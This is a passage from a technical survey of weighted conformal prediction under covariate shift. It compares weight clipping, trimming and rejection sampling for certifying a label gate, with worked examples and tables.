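Almeida and colleagues keep all the calibration problems and test thresholds one at a time, using a weighted form of the learn-then-test framework. A problem that scores above the threshold counts as a loss equal to its weight, and the average loss estimates the target's miss rate. The procedure starts at the highest threshold on a fixed grid, tests the hypothesis that the miss rate exceeds α, and moves down until it reaches a threshold where it can't reject that hypothesis. Pournaderi tested this procedure with Hoeffding–Bentkus and empirical Bernstein p-values, but not with the betting method that Almeida and colleagues prefer.

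Pournaderi compared the certificates on a smooth shift with exact weights. The five input features were uniform in the calibration distribution, and the target distribution gave more weight to high values of one feature. That feature also made the outcome noisier. Each calibration set had 2,000 points, with α = δ = 5%. The table shows how much wider the median prediction interval was than without inflation.

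| Method | Calibration sets that undercover, B = 4.1 | Extra width, B = 4.1 | Extra width, B = 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 47.9% | – | – |
| Weighted threshold, Bernstein with K² and CVaR | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Weighted threshold, Bentkus | 0.1% | 13% | 16% |
| Rejection sampling | 3.7% | 10% | 12% |
| Weighted learn-then-test, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.1% | 13% | 17% |
| Weighted learn-then-test, empirical Bernstein | 0% | 23% | 32% |

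Rejection sampling gives the narrowest intervals here because its exact binomial limit uses most of the permitted 5% failure rate, while the other certificates rarely fail. For a label gate, wider intervals mean larger label sets and more deferrals. (Bentkus's inequality is a sharper relative of Bernstein's.)

The order changes when the largest weights belong to a small part of the target. In the example with the rare subgroup, B is 21 but CVaR is 5.2. With 5,000 calibration points, the weighted threshold with Bentkus's inequality was 10% wider than without inflation, compared with 18% for rejection sampling and 27% for the better learn-then-test variant. Rejection sampling does worse here because it keeps only one point in 21, whatever share of the target the subgroup makes up. Pournaderi's rule of thumb for small α and δ = 5% is that the weighted threshold does better when CVaR is below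 about 0.45B. For a label gate on a batch that is half hard, CVaR is far above that cutoff, so rejection sampling is better for the base case.

Its drawback is that the result depends on random draws as well as data. Pournaderi reran it 300 times on each of several fixed calibration sets of 5,000 points, aiming for 95% coverage. With the rare subgroup, coverage on one of these sets ranged from 93.3 to 98.8%, and the random draws added about as much variation as drawing a new calibration set would. A developer who reruns the procedure until the gate accepts enough labels would lose the guarantee, so fixing the random seed in advance is sensible. The random draws matter less in the base case, because every hard problem is kept and chance affects only the easy ones.

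### Errors in the weights

All of these certificates assume that the developer knows v. If the developer has an estimate v̂ instead, scaled so that it averages 1 under P, marginal coverage can fall short of 1 − α by up to

½ × the average of |v̂(x) − v(x)| under P.

Lei and Candès proved this bound in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*. The quantity is the total variation distance between the true target distribution and the one described by the estimated weights, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. Wang and Goel extend the bound to weights that don't average 1, but without the factor of one half. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) notes that no coverage is lost when the chance of treatment is known. For a label gate, this would hold if the developer chose the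 problems to check at random with recorded probabilities, and checkers finished all of them.

Suppose a developer in the base case believes that 25% of the batch is hard when the true share is 50%. The weights are then 25 for hard problems and 0.76 for easy ones, instead of 50 and 0.505. The average absolute error in the weights is 0.01 × 25 + 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.5. The bound on the coverage loss is half of that, or 25 percentage points. The actual loss is smaller. The threshold leaves out 10% of the weighted distribution, all of it hard, which is 40% of the hard problems. Because half of the real batch is hard, the threshold leaves out 20% of the batch instead of the intended 10%, so coverage falls 10 points below target in a large sample.

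An error of the same size can also be harmless. Suppose half of the hard problems are algebra and half are geometry. The developer estimates the share of hard problems correctly but gives algebra a weight of 100 and geometry a weight of zero. The average absolute error is again 0.5. But if the overseer's scores have the same distribution in both subjects, the weighted distribution of scores is still correct, and so is the threshold in a large sample.

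Pournaderi bounds the loss of coverage by Δ, the largest gap between the true distribution of target scores and the one that the estimated weights imply. Δ depends only on the average weight error among problems with the same score, so errors that cancel at each score have no effect. Pournaderi estimated the weights for the smooth shift with B = 4.1 by logistic regression, using 250 to 4,000 inputs from each distribution. The total variation distance was between 2.0 and 5.8 percentage points, but Δ was at most 0.5 points. With a kernel density estimate, the total variation distance was 19 points, but Δ was only 0.3 points. The kernel estimate was useless for a certificate because its largest weight was 36 instead of 4.1, and the required inflation of 20 points exceeded the α of 10%.

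These small values of Δ offer little reassurance to developers of label gates, who choose features for the weights because those features predict difficulty. Difficulty affects the score, so an error in the weight of the hard band is the harmful kind.

The developer also can't measure Δ from the calibration data. Those data would look the same if the estimated weights described the target correctly, so no procedure that uses only the calibration set and v̂ can determine which target it is calibrating for. If the developer can put limits on each weight, they can choose a threshold that is safe for every set of weights within those limits, as *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) describes in its summary of Park and colleagues' method. Pournaderi's version for the weighted threshold uses the lower limit for scores up to the threshold and the upper limit for scores above it. In the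 base case at α = 10%, with the weight of an easy problem known, limits of 40 and 60 on the weight of a hard problem move the self-normalised threshold from the eighth-lowest hard score to the ninth. Limits of 25 and 100 move it to the highest.

With some labelled target problems, the developer can test the weights directly. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* compares the weighted distribution of calibration scores with the unweighted distribution of target scores, and uses a bootstrap to decide whether the largest gap is too big to be chance. A significant gap means that the weights are wrong or that labels depend on inputs differently in the target. The test can miss either problem, especially when there are few target labels. With 50 labels, gaps of up to about 19 percentage points would be within the range of chance even if the calibration distribution were known perfectly.

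### A tiny region with an enormous weight

Wang and Goel constructed an example in which the calibration and target distributions are close and the true weights are known, but coverage can still collapse. The calibration inputs are spread evenly over a cube. The target is the same, except that a share θ of its inputs is drawn only from a small box in one corner, which has probability p under the calibration distribution P. The weight is 1 − θ + θ/p inside the box and 1 − θ outside it. As the box shrinks, the weight inside it grows without limit, but the total variation distance never exceeds θ. The nonconformity score is the largest coordinate of the input, so inputs in the box have the lowest scores.

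Suppose θ = 10%, p = 1 in 100,000, α = 10% and the calibration set has 1,000 inputs. An input in the box has a weight of about 10,001, and every other input has a weight of 0.9. About 99% of calibration sets contain no input from the box, so all their weights are equal, and the threshold covers about 91% of the target on average. The other 1% almost always contain exactly one input from the box, which carries 92% of the weight. The self-normalised threshold is then that input's score. Because every input outside the box scores higher, the threshold covers only the inputs in the box that score no higher than this one. Coverage is therefore at most about 10% of the target, and about 5% on average.

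Placing the new problem's weight at infinity does not prevent this failure. It makes the threshold infinite for new inputs in the box, which raises coverage to about 10%, but a new input outside the box has a weight of only 0.9 and is still missed. The marginal guarantee doesn't rule it out either, since average coverage over all calibration sets is still about 90%. Even a training-conditional guarantee with δ = 5% would permit it, because such a guarantee limits how often coverage falls short but not by how much. At a nominal level of 91%, about 98% of calibration sets would give coverage of at least 90%, but 1% would give about 10% or less. Pournaderi's certificate would not give a finite threshold here, but only because B is so large.

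For a label gate, the box could be a new problem format that checkers almost never see and that the overseer finds very easy. One checked problem of that format could pull the threshold close to zero. Most prediction sets would then be empty, and a gate that defers on empty sets would accept few wrong labels. But some software always keeps the top-ranked label so that no set is empty, and the gate would then accept the overseer's label on nearly every problem.

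Learned weights make the collapse more likely. Wang and Goel analyse least-squares importance fitting, a standard method that penalises large squared weights on calibration inputs and rewards large weights on target inputs. If the fitting sample has target inputs in the box but no calibration inputs there, nothing penalises a larger weight for the box, so the method assigns the largest weight allowed. They prove that this happens with probability at least 23% over a wide range of sample sizes. In the example above, with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the probability is about 90%.

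Suppose the model allows a maximum weight of 50,000, about five times the true value, and gives inputs outside the box a weight of 0.5. The developer calibrates on 10,000 new checked problems, and about 9% of sets of this size contain exactly one problem from the box. In those sets, the true weights would give that problem 53% of the total weight, and coverage would fall to about 81%. The learned weights give it 91% of the total, and coverage falls to about 10% or less.

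## Clipping the weights and accounting for the bias

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap B' with B', which can keep a single problem from controlling the threshold. In the example where one checked problem carried 92% of the total weight and coverage collapsed, a cap of 10 would have cut that problem's share to about 1%. Clipping takes one line of code and raises the effective sample size (ESS), but the clipped weights correspond to a different mix of problems from the one the gate will be used on.

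### A different mix of problems

In the base case, a cap of 10 lowers each hard weight from 50 to 10 and leaves the easy weights at 0.505. The ten hard problems then have a combined weight of 100 and the easy ones still have 500, so hard problems make up 16.7% of the weighted calibration set instead of 50%. The ESS rises from about 40 to 287.

Suppose a threshold misses the true label on 25% of hard problems and 1% of easy ones. The true miss rate over a batch that is half hard is 13%, but the clipped weights give 16.7% × 25% + 83.3% × 1% = 5%. A developer who looked only at the clipped figures would see an ESS of 287 and have more confidence in the 5% figure than in the noisier but correct unclipped estimate, even though the calibration set still contains only ten hard problems.

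Clipping also lowers the threshold. At α = 10%, weighted conformal prediction without a cap uses the ninth-lowest of the ten hard scores. With weights capped at 10, it uses the fifth-lowest, so coverage falls from 82% to 45% on new hard problems and from 91% to 73% over the batch.

The effect is worse in the variant with one hard calibration problem. Without a cap, the gate defers every new hard problem. A cap of 10 reduces the mass at infinity from a third to 10/520, or about 2%, which is within the 10% allowance. The threshold is then the score of an easy problem, and the sets miss the true label on every hard problem. Coverage over the batch falls from 100% to about 46%. The gate deferred hard problems because it had almost no data on them, and clipping removes the deferral without adding any data.

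### The size of the bias

Each weight v is the sum of a clipped part, min(v, B'), and an excess, (v − B')⁺. The excess is the amount by which v exceeds the cap B', or zero if v is below the cap. Let μ be the mean of the clipped part under the calibration distribution P. The true weights have a mean of 1, so the excess has a mean of 1 − μ.

The target distribution Q is therefore a mixture. A share μ of it follows the distribution Q' that the clipped weights describe. The remaining share, 1 − μ, follows a distribution R that contains only inputs with weights above the cap. For any threshold,

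true miss rate = μ × (miss rate under Q') + (1 − μ) × (miss rate under R).

With a cap of 10 in the base case, μ is 0.6 and R consists entirely of hard problems, so the formula gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%, as before. The clipped calculation estimates only the miss rate under Q'. In the worst case the sets miss every label under R, and the true miss rate then exceeds the clipped one by at most 1 − μ. This is the clipping bias as Wang and Goel define it:

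Δ = mean of (v − B')⁺ under P = 1 − μ.

At a cap of 1, Δ equals the total variation distance between P and Q. Pournaderi uses a slightly smaller quantity, the total variation distance between Q and Q'. Because Q is the mixture above, this distance equals (1 − μ) times the distance between R and Q', so it never exceeds Δ. The table gives both quantities for the base case.

| Cap B' | Effective hard share | Δ | Distance from Q to Q' | ESS |
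|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no clipping) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 45 | 47.4% | 5% | 2.6% | 44 |
| 41 | 45.1% | 9% | 4.9% | 49 |
| 25 | 33.3% | 25% | 16.7% | 87 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 40% | 33.3% | 287 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 49% | 48.0% | 991 |

The weights in the last row don't quite reproduce the calibration distribution, where 1% of problems are hard, because easy problems have weight 0.505 and hard ones have weight 1.

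To keep the coverage guarantee, the developer has to run the method at a nominal level of 1 − α plus the bias. At α = 10% and a cap of 10, that level exceeds 100%, so every set would contain every label. The level stays below 100% only for caps above 40 with Δ or 33 with the smaller distance. Even at a cap of 33, the ESS is only about 61. Keeping the bias below 5% requires a cap of about 45 with Δ or 41 with the smaller distance, which raises the ESS from 40 to 44 or 49, respectively.

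The correction is also usually larger than the bias. If all the misses are hard problems, an uncorrected cap of 41 raises the miss rate in a large sample from 10% to 11.1%. The corrected level allows for a loss of five points because it must cover the case where the sets miss everything in R. With a cap of 45 and a nominal level of 95%, the threshold for a new hard problem in the base case becomes the highest of the ten hard scores. The unclipped method used the ninth-lowest, so clipping with a correction makes the gate defer more hard problems than it would without clipping.

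### Estimating the bias without labels

Since Δ = 1 − μ, a developer can estimate Δ by averaging the clipped weights over inputs from P and subtracting the result from 1. This requires no labels, and the largest weights don't need to be accurate as long as they are known to exceed the cap.

Wang and Goel assume that unlabelled inputs from P are plentiful. A label gate may not have many, because P is the distribution of problems that people check, and a random unchecked problem comes from a different distribution. With only the 1,000 checked problems of the base case, the estimate of Δ at a cap of 10 is 40%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. At a cap of 45, Δ is 5% and the standard deviation is 14 points, so the estimate is useless.

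Pournaderi notes that Δ is also the average of (1 − B'/v)⁺ over the target, so it can be estimated from target inputs. At a cap of 45, each hard problem contributes 1 − 45/50 = 0.1 and each easy one contributes nothing, which gives 5% for a batch that is half hard. With 10,000 target inputs, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.05 percentage points. But this version does depend on the values of the largest weights. If a classifier puts the hard weight at 46 instead of 50, the estimated bias falls from 5% to about 1%.

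Like the mean weight, the bias estimate also shows when the checkers have missed a whole group. If the harsher variant's calibration set has no hard problems, the estimated bias is 50% no matter how high the cap is.

### Fitting a ratio that is already clipped

Most software estimates the weights first and clips them afterwards. Wang and Goel instead build the cap into the estimation, for cases where the true ratio is unknown and may have no upper bound.

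1. Take a family of possible weight functions and clip every member at B'. Choose the clipped function w that minimises the average of w(x)²/2 over calibration inputs minus the average of w(x) over target inputs.
2. Estimate Δ from the average fitted weight on a fresh sample from P.
3. Run weighted conformal prediction with the fitted weights at level 1 − α + Δ̂ + 3ε, where Δ̂ is the estimated bias and ε allows for error in the fitted weights.

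Apart from a constant, the objective in step 1 is half the average squared distance between w and the true ratio v. Among functions that can't exceed B', the closest one to v is min(v, B'), so the fit estimates the clipped ratio directly. An unclipped fit also has to estimate how far the largest weights exceed the cap, often from one or two inputs, and errors in that estimate can affect the weights of other inputs.

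The difference disappears if the weights depend only on difficulty bands. Wang and Goel show that the best clipped weight for a band is then the smaller of the cap and the ratio of the band's target count to its calibration count (for samples of equal size). Clipping afterwards gives the same weight. The new fitting method therefore matters for weights from a model with many features, but not for the two-band example.

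The extra 3ε in step 3 restores marginal coverage. For coverage with a single calibration set, the allowance is 5ε, and the theorem then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. It places coverage between

1 − α − 2√(2Δ_R) and 1 − α + 2Δ + 12ε + 2√(2Δ_R),

where Δ_R measures how far the family of weight functions is from containing the true clipped ratio.

The theorem assumes covariate shift, a continuous distribution of scores, a clipping bias of at most one half, and fitted weights that are accurate on average. The developer can't estimate Δ_R, so a badly chosen family can cause undercoverage that the correction doesn't address.

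Most guarantees of this kind have no upper limit, so a method that always returned every label would also satisfy them. The upper limit here is informative only if the bias is small. In the base case, with a cap of 45 and α = 10%, 2Δ is 10 points, so the upper limit is at least 100%.

Wang and Goel prove that the number of calibration problems needed depends on the cap, not on the size of the unclipped weights, but the constants in the proof are very large. One condition is m ≥ 32B'² log(4/δ)/ε². With a cap of 45 and α = 10%, ε must be below 1% to keep the nominal level under 100%, so at δ = 5% the condition requires more than 2.8 billion checked problems. The amount of unlabelled data required from P grows with the fourth power of the cap. The theorem explains why clipping can work, but it requires too much data for a developer to use it to certify a label gate.

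### Power-law weights and two-band weights

Clipping works best when weights have a long tail but each part of the tail accounts for little of the target. Wang and Goel give an example in which x is uniform between 0 and 1 under P and the weight is 1/(2√x). The probability of a weight above t is 1/(4t²), so the mean squared weight is infinite. Adding up this probability for all t above the cap gives the bias:

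Δ = 1/(4B').

Ignoring the shift could lower coverage by up to 25 percentage points. A cap of 10 reduces the possible loss to 2.5 points, and a cap of 25 reduces it to 1. Setting x = t² shows that these are also the weights in the earlier example where the chance of a check is proportional to a problem's tractability t. With a cap of 10, a large sample has an ESS of about 540 per 1,000 checked problems. Without a cap, the ratio of ESS to calibration size would fall towards zero as the calibration set grew.

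Clipping causes more bias when the weights have a heavier tail. If the chance of a check is proportional to t², the bias at a cap of B' is about 0.385/√B'. A cap of 10 then gives a bias of 12 points, and reducing it to 2.5 points requires a cap of about 237.

Wang and Goel show that no fixed cap is always sufficient, using a population with just two kinds of input. One kind has probability p under P, and the two are equally common in the target. This is the two-band running example, with p as the hard share. With a cap of B', the bias is 1/2 − pB', so keeping it at 5% requires a cap of 0.45/p, which is 45 in the base case and 450 in the harsher variant. The required cap is 90% of the hard weight in both, so it grows in proportion to that weight.

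### Experiments with different caps

Wang and Goel tested their method on iWildCam, a set of 203,029 wildlife camera photographs in which the task is to identify the species from 182 possibilities. The nonconformity score was one minus the model's probability for the species, the same kind of score a label gate would use. In each of 30 trials, they drew 20 camera locations from the training data and 20 from a test set that shared no locations with the training data. They discarded the labels of half the test photographs, used those photographs to estimate the weights, and measured coverage on the other half against a target of 80%.

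Unweighted conformal prediction covered too little on average. Ordinary weighting, the clipped method and a method based on regularised quantile regression all averaged close to 80% coverage. The clipped method's coverage varied least from trial to trial.

Average coverage stayed close to 80% with the smaller caps tested but fell well below it with caps of 40 and 80. A likely cause is that a high cap lets the weights fit noise in the sample, which the method was designed to prevent. Clipping bias can't explain the drop, because that bias shrinks as the cap rises.

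Low caps sometimes do worse than high ones. The same paper used data on 1,994 US communities to predict violent crime rates, and created four shifts, each by dividing the communities according to the share of one racial group. When the target was communities with larger Black populations, most methods, including clipping with low caps, had coverage far below the target level. Only ordinary weighting and clipping with high caps avoided this. For the shifts based on Hispanic and Asian populations, the clipped method's coverage averaged close to the target level and varied little, while coverage under ordinary weighting varied a lot.

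A third experiment used normally distributed inputs with 100 features and 600 examples. Higher caps made coverage more variable, and the lowest cap, 2.5, slightly reduced average coverage at larger shifts. This is the usual trade-off between bias and variance, and in the other two datasets the best compromise differed from one shift to another.

Cross-validation is an unreliable way to find that compromise, because the fitting objective contains squared weights and is very noisy when the cap is high. Wang and Goel suggest adding a penalty proportional to B'√(d/m) to the fitting objective, where d is the number of features and m the number of inputs, and choosing the cap that minimises the total. In a simulation with 200 features and a penalty strength of 0.5, this total tracked the true error in the weights well for samples of 50 to 500. With weaker penalties, the total was lowest at the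 highest cap, where the weights were overfitted. The developer still has to choose the penalty strength, and the criterion measures error in the weights, not in coverage.

### Choosing the cap before seeing the labels

Pournaderi addresses a simpler problem, in which the developer knows the ratio and clips it deliberately. The aim is again a training-conditional certificate. For a given cap, the certified method runs at

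1 − α + bias + γ,

where the bias is the distance from Q to Q' and γ is the allowance for an unlucky calibration set. A lower cap increases the bias and usually reduces γ. Both depend only on the weights and the number of calibration problems, so the developer can choose the cap that minimises their sum before looking at any scores.

The order matters because, in the base case, lowering the cap also lowers the threshold, so the gate accepts more labels. A developer who tried several caps and kept the one with the most accepted labels would select for thresholds that are too low.

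Rejection sampling can also use a cap B', keeping each calibration problem with probability v/B', or with certainty if its weight v exceeds the cap. A lower cap keeps more problems, but they represent Q' instead of Q, so the tolerated miss rate has to fall from α to α minus the bias.

Pournaderi compared the two methods on the earlier example of a rare subgroup, which makes up about 1% of the target and has a weight of 21. A cap of 1 removes nearly all of the subgroup's extra weight, but the bias is only one percentage point because the subgroup is so small. With a cap of 5, the bias is 0.8 points. The table shows how much wider the median prediction interval was than with the uncorrected weighted threshold, for α = δ = 5%. The weighted threshold uses Bentkus's inequality.

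| Calibration points | Weighted threshold, no cap | Weighted threshold, chosen cap | Rejection sampling, no cap | Rejection sampling, chosen cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19.2% | 13.5% (cap 5) | 36.8% | 11.8% (cap 1) |
| 5,000 | 10.4% | 9.5% (cap 10) | 18.4% | 9.3% (cap 1) |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | 4.8% (no clipping) | 7.8% | 7.6% (no clipping) |

The chosen cap rises with the number of calibration points because sampling error shrinks with more data and the bias does not. Rejection sampling gains more from clipping than the weighted threshold does, since the number of points it keeps depends directly on the cap. Pournaderi found the same pattern on two real datasets reweighted to create a shift. With about 2,000 points available to both methods, clipping reduced the extra width of rejection sampling from 47% to 35% on wine-quality data and from 94% to 51% on abalone data. It reduced the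 extra width of the weighted threshold by only two or three percentage points.

When the shift is mild, an even simpler option is to ignore the weights and run an unweighted certificate with a tolerance of α minus the total variation distance between P and Q. For the rare subgroup, this did as well as clipped rejection sampling at 2,000 and 5,000 points. By Pournaderi's approximation, the unclipped weighted threshold starts to do better than the unweighted certificate at about 7,500 points.

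The finding that clipping does little harm here applies only to average coverage. A developer who wants to accept labels from the subgroup would still need separate evidence about it.

The opposite case is a batch in which half the problems are hard. The next table applies Pournaderi's formulas to the base case with α = 10% and δ = 5%, and shows how many checked problems each certificate needs before it can give a finite threshold. The weighted threshold here uses the Bernstein certificate with K² and CVaR.

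| Cap B' | Tolerance left after the bias | Weighted threshold | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no clipping) | 10% | about 3,250 | about 1,450 |
| 45 | 7.4% | about 4,080 | about 1,890 |
| 41 | 5.1% | about 5,560 | about 2,610 |

Clipping increases the number of checks for both methods. Lowering the cap from 50 to 41 reduces the largest normalised weight by only a tenth, from 50 to 45, but uses half the tolerance. The weights can't be ignored either, because the total variation distance is 49%.

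The bias is hard to certify when it comes from a rare group. In the subgroup example with 5,000 calibration points, Pournaderi replaced the exact bias and other properties of the weights with confidence limits computed from unlabelled inputs drawn from P. With 10,000 or 100,000 of these inputs, the procedure typically left the weights unclipped, because the limits could not show that the bias was small enough. With a million, it set the cap at 8, and the intervals were 12% wider than without a correction, compared with 10% when the properties were known exactly.

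### Caps chosen by habit

Many methods clip weights by a fixed rule without correcting for the resulting bias. Hennhöfer and Preisach average the estimated ratios from several classifiers, then clip them to empirical quantiles to limit the resolution collapse described earlier. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) suggests capping weights at a multiple of their average, but it uses the weights to improve a quantile regression, so bias in them doesn't directly change the population for which the final threshold is valid.

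When weights are assigned by difficulty band, a small change in the quantile used as the cap can have a large effect. In the base case, the ten hard problems have the top 1% of the 1,000 calibration weights. The 99th percentile is therefore the weight of an easy problem, 0.505, and clipping there makes all the weights equal. (Software that interpolates between neighbouring values gives a cap of about 1, which is little better.) The 99.5th percentile is 50, and clipping there changes nothing, so raising the cap by half a percentile point takes the method from no correction for the shift to full correction. A cap at ten times the average weight would be 10, with the bias of 33 to 40 points described above.

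Clipping has a sound basis in importance sampling, where the aim is usually an accurate estimate of an average. In *Truncated Importance Sampling*, Ionides (2008) proposed replacing each weight w with the smaller of w and a cap τ that grows with the number of samples n. For a quantity h, the bias is minus the average of h × (w − τ)⁺ under the sampling distribution. The variance is at most τ/n times the average of h² under the target. Both approach zero if τ grows without limit but more slowly than n, even when the unclipped estimate has infinite variance.

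Ionides recommends a cap of about √n as a general choice. Under the theory, the cap should be higher when the tails are heavier, which he describes as slightly strange. A heavier tail contains more of the target, so clipping it adds bias faster than it reduces variance.

With 1,000 checked problems, the √n rule caps the weights at about 32. In the base case, this cap gives a Δ of 18 points, and even the smaller distance is 11 points. Both exceed α = 10%, so no correction could restore the guarantee. The rule stops clipping once there are 2,500 checked problems in the base case and 250,000 in the harsher variant.

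Ionides also gives a way to choose the cap τ from the data by minimising an estimate of the squared bias plus the variance. This suits mean squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but for a coverage guarantee a threshold that is too low is worse, because it breaks the guarantee, while one that is too high only makes the sets larger. The bias estimate also comes from the sampled weights above the cap, so if the calibration set contains no hard problems, the estimate is zero for every cap above 0.505.

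A developer who knows the true ratio can reduce the variance without introducing this bias. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* adjusts the weighted distribution of scores using the fact that the true weights have a mean of 1 under P. With difficulty bands, this has the same effect in large samples as giving the hard band exactly its target share, however many hard problems the checkers found. The adjusted threshold has the lowest possible variance in large samples, but it loses the finite-sample marginal guarantee. In the base case, the variance of coverage falls by only about 6%, because nearly all of it comes from having just ten hard scores.

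## Trimming inputs and narrowing what the guarantee covers

Clipping lowers an extreme weight, while trimming removes the input that has it. Wang and Goel treat these as different methods. "Trimming" can itself mean two things. A developer can drop heavily weighted problems from the calibration set and still let the gate label every input, or can also remove such inputs from the target, so that the gate defers all of them. Without a further correction, the coverage guarantee holds only if the developer trims both the calibration set and the target.

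### Trimming the calibration set alone

Suppose the developer in the base case drops every calibration problem with a weight above 10. This removes the ten hard problems and leaves the 990 easy ones, which all have the same weight, so the ESS rises from 39.6 to 990.

At α = 10%, the threshold for a new easy problem is now the 892nd-lowest easy score. A new hard problem still has a weight of 50, which raises its threshold only to the 981st-lowest easy score. The sets therefore miss the true label on every hard problem, and coverage over the batch is 45%, about the same as with no weighting.

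Dropping the one hard calibration problem does less damage in the harsher variant. Provided the software includes the new problem's own weight, the gate then defers every new hard problem, as it does when checkers find no hard calibration problems.

### Trimming the target as well

The developer can instead have the gate defer every input with a weight above 10, regardless of the overseer's answer. Restricting P and Q to the remaining inputs only multiplies the likelihood ratio by a constant, so weighted conformal prediction is still valid for them. In the base case, the remaining inputs are the easy problems, and the calibration set represents them without any weighting.

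| | No trimming | Calibration set only | Calibration set and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration problems used | 1,000 | 990 | 990 |
| ESS | 39.6 | 990 | 990 |
| Share of the batch open to the gate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Coverage of easy problems | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage of hard problems | 82% | 0% | all deferred |
| Coverage of the inputs open to the gate | 91% | 45% | 90% |

The last two columns have the same calibration set and the same ESS, so a reader who sees only those figures can't tell a broken guarantee from a valid one. The developer should also report the trimming rule, the share of the target it removes, and the population that the guarantee still covers. The share must refer to the target because, in the base case, the rule removes 1% of the calibration set but 50% of the batch, so "we trimmed 1% of the data" would be true but very misleading. Counting the deferred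 problems as covered would raise coverage to 95%, which is misleading in the same way as coverage from vacuous sets.

The guarantee covers whatever inputs the rule keeps, which may differ from those the developer intended. Suppose a classifier supplies the weights and gives 4% of hard problems a low weight by mistake. The gate then handles 2,000 hard problems along with 50,000 easy ones. If the threshold misses all 2,000, coverage falls from 90% to 86.5%.

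Trimming can remove only part of the hard band. In the three-band example, one checked open-ended problem represented 30% of the batch, and the gate deferred all new open-ended problems anyway. Trimming only the open-ended band leaves 70% of the batch and raises the ESS from 10.6 to 104. It also stops the checked open-ended problem from lowering the threshold for short-answer problems, whose coverage rises from 60% to 70%. Average coverage over the remaining inputs is 91%.

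### Cut-offs from causal inference

Trimming is common in causal inference, where e(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x is treated. The variance of a comparison between treated and untreated people at x is proportional to 1/(e(x)(1 − e(x))), which is very large when almost everyone or almost no one with those characteristics is treated.

In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) asked which subpopulation gives the most precise estimate of an average effect. Dropping people with high variance lowers the average variance but leaves a smaller sample. They showed that in the optimal subpopulation, no one's variance is more than twice the subpopulation's average. The factor of two arises because the variance of the estimate is the sum of the individual variances divided by the square of the number of people.

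A label gate has outcomes only for checked problems, so the weight v(x) takes the place of this variance. The most precise subset is then the one with the highest ESS, which for large m is

m × (share of the target kept) / (average weight over the kept target inputs).

This gives 39.6 for the whole batch and 990 for the easy band. Both satisfy the "twice the average" condition, so that condition alone can't determine which to keep. For the whole batch, twice the average weight is 50.5, just above the hard weight of 50. Crump and colleagues' procedure compares the variance at every cut-off and would select the easy band. Its only criterion is precision, so it includes no benefit for covering hard problems.

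They also suggest dropping everyone whose treatment probability is outside the range 0.1 to 0.9, a rule of thumb repeated in the published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009). Across the probability distributions they tried, the variance after trimming this way was never more than 4% above the optimum. But those distributions described treatments that a fair share of people receive. In the base case, the chance of a check is 1.98% for easy problems and 0.02% for hard ones, so the rule would discard the whole pool.

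A developer could apply the upper limit to r(x), the classifier's probability that an input came from the target, but the cut-off weight would then depend on how many unlabelled inputs the developer collected. With equal numbers of target and calibration inputs, r(x) = 0.9 corresponds to a weight of 9, so the rule removes the hard band. With nine times as many target inputs as calibration inputs, the same r(x) corresponds to a weight of 1.

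Trimming can remove most of a sample. Crump and colleagues applied their method to a job-training programme, with 185 trainees and a comparison group of 2,490 people from a national survey. Average earnings in the year before the programme were about $1,500 for the trainees and $19,000 for the comparison group. The optimal cut-off dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people and reduced the calculated variance by a factor of 160,000. Estimates for different subpopulations differed in sign. Crump and colleagues recommend reporting the precise estimate for the subpopulation alongside the imprecise one for everyone.

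### Weights that define a population

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, object that results can be sensitive to the cut-off and that the trimmed population is hard to interpret. In their framework, the analyst chooses the population explicitly through a function h(x), which sets how much each kind of unit counts. A treated unit then gets weight h(x)/e(x). The table applies this to a label gate, where e(x) is the chance of a check.

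| Population | Weight of a checked problem | Hard share in the base case |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1/e | 50% |
| Unchecked problems | (1 − e)/e | 50.5% |
| Checked problems | 1 | 1% |
| Overlap population | 1 − e | 1.02% |
| Pool without problems whose e is below 1% | 1/e, or 0 if trimmed | 0% |

Li and colleagues favour the overlap population, with h(x) = e(x)(1 − e(x)). Its weights never exceed 1, and they give the most precise estimate of an average effect if outcomes are equally variable everywhere. This population is meaningful in medicine because it emphasises patients for whom doctors currently use both treatments. For a label gate, overlap weights are nearly uniform, because checkers reach so few problems that 1 − e is almost 1. The overlap population is then as easy as the calibration set.

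### Bias and unusual errors after trimming

Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, studied the bias that arises when a researcher trims the sample but still wants the average for the whole population. The bias is roughly minus the trimmed share times the average outcome among the trimmed units. If the outcome is an error by the overseer, the estimate therefore treats the dropped problems as error-free.

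For example, suppose a problem's chance of being checked is t², where tractability t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so checkers reach about 1,000 problems in a pool of 3,000. Suppose also that the overseer is wrong on a quarter of the least tractable problems. Ma and Wang's formula then puts the cut-off with the smallest mean squared error at a 0.76% chance of being checked. Problems below the cut-off make up 8.7% of the pool, and dropping them lowers the estimated error rate by 2.2 percentage points. This bias is substantial, since the estimate's standard deviation is about 3 points.

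The cut-off also affects the shape of the errors. When the weights have infinite variance, as they do here, a cut-off far below the best one leaves the errors heavy-tailed, and one far above it makes them normally distributed but not centred on zero. At the best cut-off, the errors are neither normal nor centred on zero, so an ordinary confidence interval, which assumes both, is wrong.

Ma and Wang correct the bias by fitting a curve to the outcomes of units with low probabilities and using it to fill in the trimmed part. They build confidence intervals by repeating the whole procedure on small subsamples. They warn that the correction can be unreliable if many units have a probability very close to zero, which rules it out for the base case, where half the pool has a 0.02% chance of a check.

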